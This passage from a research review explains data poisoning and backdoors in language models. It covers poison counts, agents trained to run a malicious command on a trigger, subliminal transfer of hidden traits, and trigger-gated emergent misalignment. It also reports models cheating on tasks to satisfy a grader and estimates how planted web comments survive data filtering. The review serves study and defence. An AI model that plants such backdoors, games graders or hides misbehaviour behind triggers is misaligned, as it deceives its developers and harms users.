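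Souly and colleagues planted a different behaviour in Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion weights. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched about equally often, even though the share of such examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Packing many poisoned examples into one training batch made each less effective. The researchers suspect a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned examples, and a packed batch uses up many examples in one step.

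In a third set of experiments, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same pattern.

The pretraining result alone leaves some doubt about the cause, because the larger models had both more weights and more clean text. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might have offset the dilution. The runs with half and double the text keep model size fixed, but vary the text only by a factor of four. The fine-tuning runs are better evidence because they vary the clean data by a factor of 100 in the same model.

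Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says the result applies to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

### Damage without a trigger

The share of poisoned data does matter for a model's general quality. Take a model with one weight $\theta$, a clean loss of $\theta^2$ and a poisoned loss of $(\theta-1)^2$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the data is poisoned, training minimises

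$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\theta^2 + \varepsilon\,(\theta-1)^2$$

and ends at $\theta = \varepsilon$. The loss on clean data is then $\varepsilon^2$, so halving the share of poison cuts the damage to a quarter. Clean data pull the weight back towards zero here, while clean text without a trigger does little to oppose a rule about the trigger.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this general damage in language models. They planted no backdoor and corrupted larger shares of the text than an attacker usually would. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text was roughly $C\varepsilon^a$, where the power $a$ was not a whole number and changed with model size and training length. They proved that a smooth loss like the one in the example can produce only whole-number powers, usually 2.

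Halder and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that rare examples carry much of the information in real data. A method that limits the influence of extreme examples keeps out some poison but also loses some of this information. The best limit depends on the share of poison, which produces a fractional power. They proved the effect in an artificial regression problem and offer the link to language models as a hypothesis. They didn't test whether the number or the share of poisoned documents determines a backdoor's success.

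### Whether a planted behaviour survives further training

An attacker who poisons web text needs the planted behaviour to last through all the training that developers do afterwards. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted the behaviour of running a malicious command when a trigger appeared, and followed it through to a finished agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then turned the models into agents using only clean data.

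Their measure counts a prompt as a success for the attacker if the agent produces the command at least once in 32 attempts, so these percentages can be much higher than the chance that a single attempt produces it. For example, if every attempt had an independent 8% chance, about 93% of prompts would count as successes.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
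| Ordinary file paths of one kind | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| A rare string of characters | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

All three models were trained on the same amount of poisoned data, so the larger ones were more vulnerable. Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean one, and the agents almost never produced the command without the trigger.

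The attack needed far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues lowered the share of poison for the 4-billion-weight model in single runs with the rare string, and the attack worked on 20.0% of prompts at 0.1% poison, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. Even the lowest share meant 2,500 documents, ten times as many as had been enough for gibberish. This shows that 250 is not a general threshold, but it doesn't refute Souly and colleagues, because a command that must survive post-training is a harder target and the two groups measured success differently. The two papers share some authors, including Rando and Nicholas Carlini, so Hu and colleagues' work is not an independent check.

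Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend with model size in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They planted preferences between rival companies, such as Citroën over Renault, with no trigger apart from the topic. They measured each preference by checking which of two sentences, identical except for the order of the names, the model assigned a higher probability. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the preference of the smallest model (65 million weights) rose by 18.6 percentage points, and 7.4 points remained after fine-tuning on clean conversations. In the largest model (1.3 billion weights), it rose by 19.0 points, and only 2.6 remained. The test used 20 pairs of sentences for each of three rivalries, so 2.6 points is hard to distinguish from zero.

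The presence of a trigger may explain part of the difference. Ordinary fine-tuning changes how a model answers common questions, including questions about cars, but the fine-tuning data contains no examples of the rare string or the attacker's file paths. Similarly, in the digit example, training on unmarked images did not change the mark's weight.

Clean training sometimes removes triggered behaviour too, so that explanation can't be complete. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) made the trigger work more than 90% of the time. In the runs where 0.5% of the refusals had been poisoned, the trigger no longer made a visible difference after a further round of clean training, which taught the models to prefer harmless responses. Souly and colleagues also found that their language-switching backdoor slowly faded when they continued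 pretraining on clean text. Clean data probably weaken a backdoor more when they train the same behaviour that the trigger controls, as examples of refusals do, but none of these experiments isolates that factor.

### When clean examples strengthen the poison

Whether a model learns a backdoor can depend on the clean examples in its training data as well as the number of poisoned ones. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean examples created the backdoor. In their simplest test, they took a small network that could already read handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label "7", together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch.

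When the researchers put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified only 9.8% of them as 7. It could fit its training data by classifying every digit from 0 to 4 as a 7, with or without a patch. The researchers then added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, so that rule no longer fit the data, and the share of new patched images classified as 7 rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of ordinary 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the effect depended on which clean images were added.

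The training data for the attacks on image classifiers in earlier sections already contained this contrast, because the dataset had thousands of ordinary 7s alongside the marked ones. An attacker who poisons part of a labelled dataset doesn't need to add ordinary examples, because the rest of the dataset supplies them.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model that has two weights, one for the task and one for the trigger. In a poisoned example both are present, and their sum should be 1, meaning that the model shows the planted behaviour. In a clean example only the task is present, and its weight should be 0. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples of the same kind, training minimises

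$$n_p\,(w_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{trigger}} - 1)^2 + (n_c + a)\,w_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,w_{\text{trigger}}^2$$

where $a$ and $c$ are penalties for changing the weights. The penalty on the trigger, $c$, is much larger, because a name is a small part of a prompt and the model must change its weight a lot to produce the same effect. Setting both slopes to zero gives

$$w_{\text{trigger}} = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)}$$

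Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the trigger gets a weight of only 0.03, because the task's weight is easier to change. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises the trigger's weight to 0.76. With the same number of clean examples but only 100 poisoned ones, the weight is 0.06, so the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. If the clean examples are of a different kind from the poisoned ones, the formula multiplies $n_c$ by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how similar the two kinds are.

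This may explain why extra clean data made so little difference in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. For every harmful request with the trigger, their data included one without the trigger that the model refused, so the contrast was always present. The extra clean data consisted of harmless requests, which would be nearly irrelevant under the formula.

### Traits that the examples do not show

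A classifier with a Trojan learns roughly what the poisoned examples show, but language models sometimes also learn traits that don't appear in their training text. Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pass a trait, such as a fondness for owls, to another through text unrelated to the trait. They found that this effect, called subliminal learning, works only if the two models start from the same weights.

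Clarke and colleagues combined this effect with a trigger. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, to answer only in German, and had it continue sequences of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only responses that were lists of whole numbers, so the training data contained no German. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the new copy answered 72% of ordinary questions from Michael in German, and no questions from anyone else in German.

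The lists must contain some trace of the German instruction, much as the squares of blank background contained a trace of how each photograph was made. The trace alone was not enough, because removing the names from all the examples reduced the share of German answers to zero in nine settings. Extra training doesn't explain the result, since training on the 5,000 lists for just as long had no effect.

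The share of lists that are poisoned can be a misleading guide to whether the model learns the planted behaviour. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the model answered in German 58.7% of the time when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and never when all of them were. With 100,000 clean lists, it needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the behaviour. But once a training batch contained fewer than one poisoned list on average, adding more clean lists weakened the effect.

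Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also generalise from narrow facts to a whole persona. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with obsolete American names from the 1830s. The model then behaved like someone from the 19th century on other subjects, possibly because "this is a text from the 19th century" is a shorter rule than a list of 208 names. Open models showed a much weaker effect, but Clarke and colleagues strengthened it by giving the old names to a user named Michael and modern names to other users.

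The most worrying trait of this kind is emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In one experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a model trained on risky financial advice became misaligned on every kind of prompt. When they attached a trigger to the bad advice and added ordinary instructions and responses to the training data, the misalignment appeared only with the trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found a well-behaved model.

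They also tested a safety measure called inoculation prompting. Developers who have to train a model on examples of bad behaviour add an instruction to behave that way, so that the model behaves badly only when told to. Here the examples showed a model cheating on small tasks to satisfy the grader, and the instruction was to care only about passing. The clean examples were the model's own honest answers to similar tasks. The table compares this experiment with the others.

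| Poisoned examples | Behaviour measured with the trigger | Poisoned examples only | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a model told to answer in German | Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Old bird names | Sounding like the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Cheating on small tasks | Misaligned answers to other questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits 0 to 4 with a patch, labelled "7" | Reading other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

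The untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time with the same instruction, so training on the cheating alone had hardly any effect. The model trained on the mixture gave them 4.5% of the time with a normal instruction. The instruction meant to contain the bad behaviour had become its trigger, although the developers in this scenario would not have wanted to plant one. This is a new kind of natural backdoor, which arises from how developers arrange their own training data.

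Less similar clean data had less effect. Replacing the model's own answers with Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, gave 9.7% misaligned answers. Replacing them with school mathematics problems gave 6.0%, no more than the cheating alone.

The misalignment rates may exaggerate how misaligned a finished model would be, because they are the highest that each run reached during training, with only three runs per setting. Another language model judged the 19th-century answers, and Clarke and colleagues found it lenient. They tested two small language models and nearly always trained only a small set of added weights. When they trained all the weights of one model, in most runs it learned to answer in German but later lost the behaviour. With a simpler optimiser, which doesn't adapt the step size for each weight, the German numbers had no effect.

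Clean examples are not always necessary either. With 50,000 or more poisoned lists, Gemma-3-4b-it, the other model, learned to answer Michael in German without any clean ones. In Betley and colleagues' work, 90 poisoned examples alone produced a persona, and adding 3,000 ordinary ones restricted it to prompts with the trigger. Earlier studies of subliminal learning even found that clean data weaken it. According to Clarke and colleagues, the transfer nearly disappeared in one such study when a quarter of the data came from a teacher without the trait. These results only partly fit the regression model, which predicts that without clean data the trigger would stay weak no matter how many poisoned examples there were. Cloud is also an author of the new paper, so it doesn't independently confirm subliminal learning.

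### Triggers that nobody wrote into the data

A model can also learn to respond to a range of instructions similar to its trigger, including ones that its training examples never contained. Clarke and colleagues tested a new instruction that resembled the one from training but didn't mention cheating. The model trained on the mixture with 20% poisoned examples gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model.

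Hu and colleagues found a clearer case, in which a file-path trigger worked on 92.2% of prompts with paths that appeared in the poisoned documents and 92.0% of prompts with paths that did not. The model had generalised from particular paths to what they had in common, as a classifier does when it recognises a new photograph of a bird. A defender who found every poisoned document would therefore still not have a complete list of the texts that trigger the behaviour.

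Searching a finished language model for a trigger is harder than searching an image model. A computer can try every pattern in a small block of pixels, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^25 phrases of five tokens, far too many to try. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional methods are inadequate for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Statistical checks of the weights are fast but become much less effective in large models. Reconstructing the trigger worked better as models grew, but it takes far more computing.

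TrojAI studied natural Trojans in large language models separately from those in image classifiers. Reese and colleagues report that a detector built for one kind of data often fails on another, even if the underlying idea carries over. The thresholds that separated planted from natural patches on road signs therefore can't be assumed to work on text.

Chen and colleagues' study of code models suggests that natural triggers can spread in some of the same ways as planted traits. A trigger found in one model could also work in another that was trained on the same data, had the same design, or had learned from the first model's answers. Of the defences they tested, only unlearning a trigger after finding it was consistently effective. Defences that filter the training data had less to detect, because nobody had put anything suspicious in it.

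### When the trigger is a name

An attacker can plant a prejudice in a language model. Souly and colleagues describe a study in which Wan and colleagues poisoned the examples used to fine-tune the language model T5. As few as 100 poisoned examples made the model treat arbitrary words or phrases as negative. If the chosen phrase names a group of people, the planted dataset bias produces a social bias against that group.

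Accidental patterns in training data can have the same effect. In the comments that Kirichenko and colleagues used, mentions of social groups were correlated with the label "toxic", and models learned to rely on that link. In both cases, a model treats a name as evidence about the text around it. An attacker can choose a name that is rare in ordinary tests, but the names in the comments were common enough for researchers to measure the harm in a group of test examples.

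An attacker can also choose a trigger unrelated to the people or ideas the model is biased against. Keshavs (2026), according to Clarke and colleagues, used subliminal learning to plant a political bias in Qwen3.5-9B that appeared only when the response began in a certain way. The poisoned share of the 20,000 examples ranged from 0.5% to 20%, and the effect did not grow in proportion to it. An ordinary test for political bias would miss this behaviour unless a response happened to begin with the trigger. A test for unfair treatment of people, which is different from political bias, would have the same weakness.

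### Planting text on the public web

These experiments put the poison directly into the training data. On the real web, a planted text also has to survive collection and filtering. Graf and colleagues estimated its chances for one route, comments that strangers can post on other people's web pages. They multiplied three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page takes comments}) \times P(\text{text extracted}) \times P(\text{not filtered out})$$

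They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. To avoid posting anything on real sites, they replaced existing comments in their own copies of the pages. The usual software extracted the new text in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of the extracted pages then passed the filters for format, language and quality. Together, these rates mean that about 0.13% of all the pages would carry new comment text into the training data. If the same rate applied to all of Common Crawl, it would affect about twice as many documents as Wikipedia contributes to one large open collection of training text.

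At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. Graf and colleagues take the target of 250 from Souly and colleagues, but it is probably too low for comments. The comments had 37.5 words on average, while Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents had 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments contain much less poisoned text. Some developers also rewrite pages with a language model before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the planted opinions.

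The estimate also assumes that a site with visible comments would accept new ones from a program, although many sites block these. It uses the filters of only one open collection. The same method gave a reassuring result for advertisements, whose text doesn't normally reach the training data.

A journalist has shown that planting false text can work on public chatbots. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes his account of writing an article on his own website that ranked technology reporters by skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. He invented everything in it, including the championship he based the ranking on. Within 24 hours, chatbots including Google's Gemini were repeating his claims.

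The chatbots probably found his page by searching the web and repeated it without any change to their weights, although the title calls this poisoning training data. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, and they repeated his claim too soon to have learned it in pretraining, which takes much longer than a day for a large model. If so, deleting the page should eventually stop them, whereas deleting a poisoned document from the web does not change a model that has already learned from it. His experiment confirms that one false page can change what chatbots tell people. To show that the page had poisoned a model, someone would have to turn off web search and find that the model still ranked him first.
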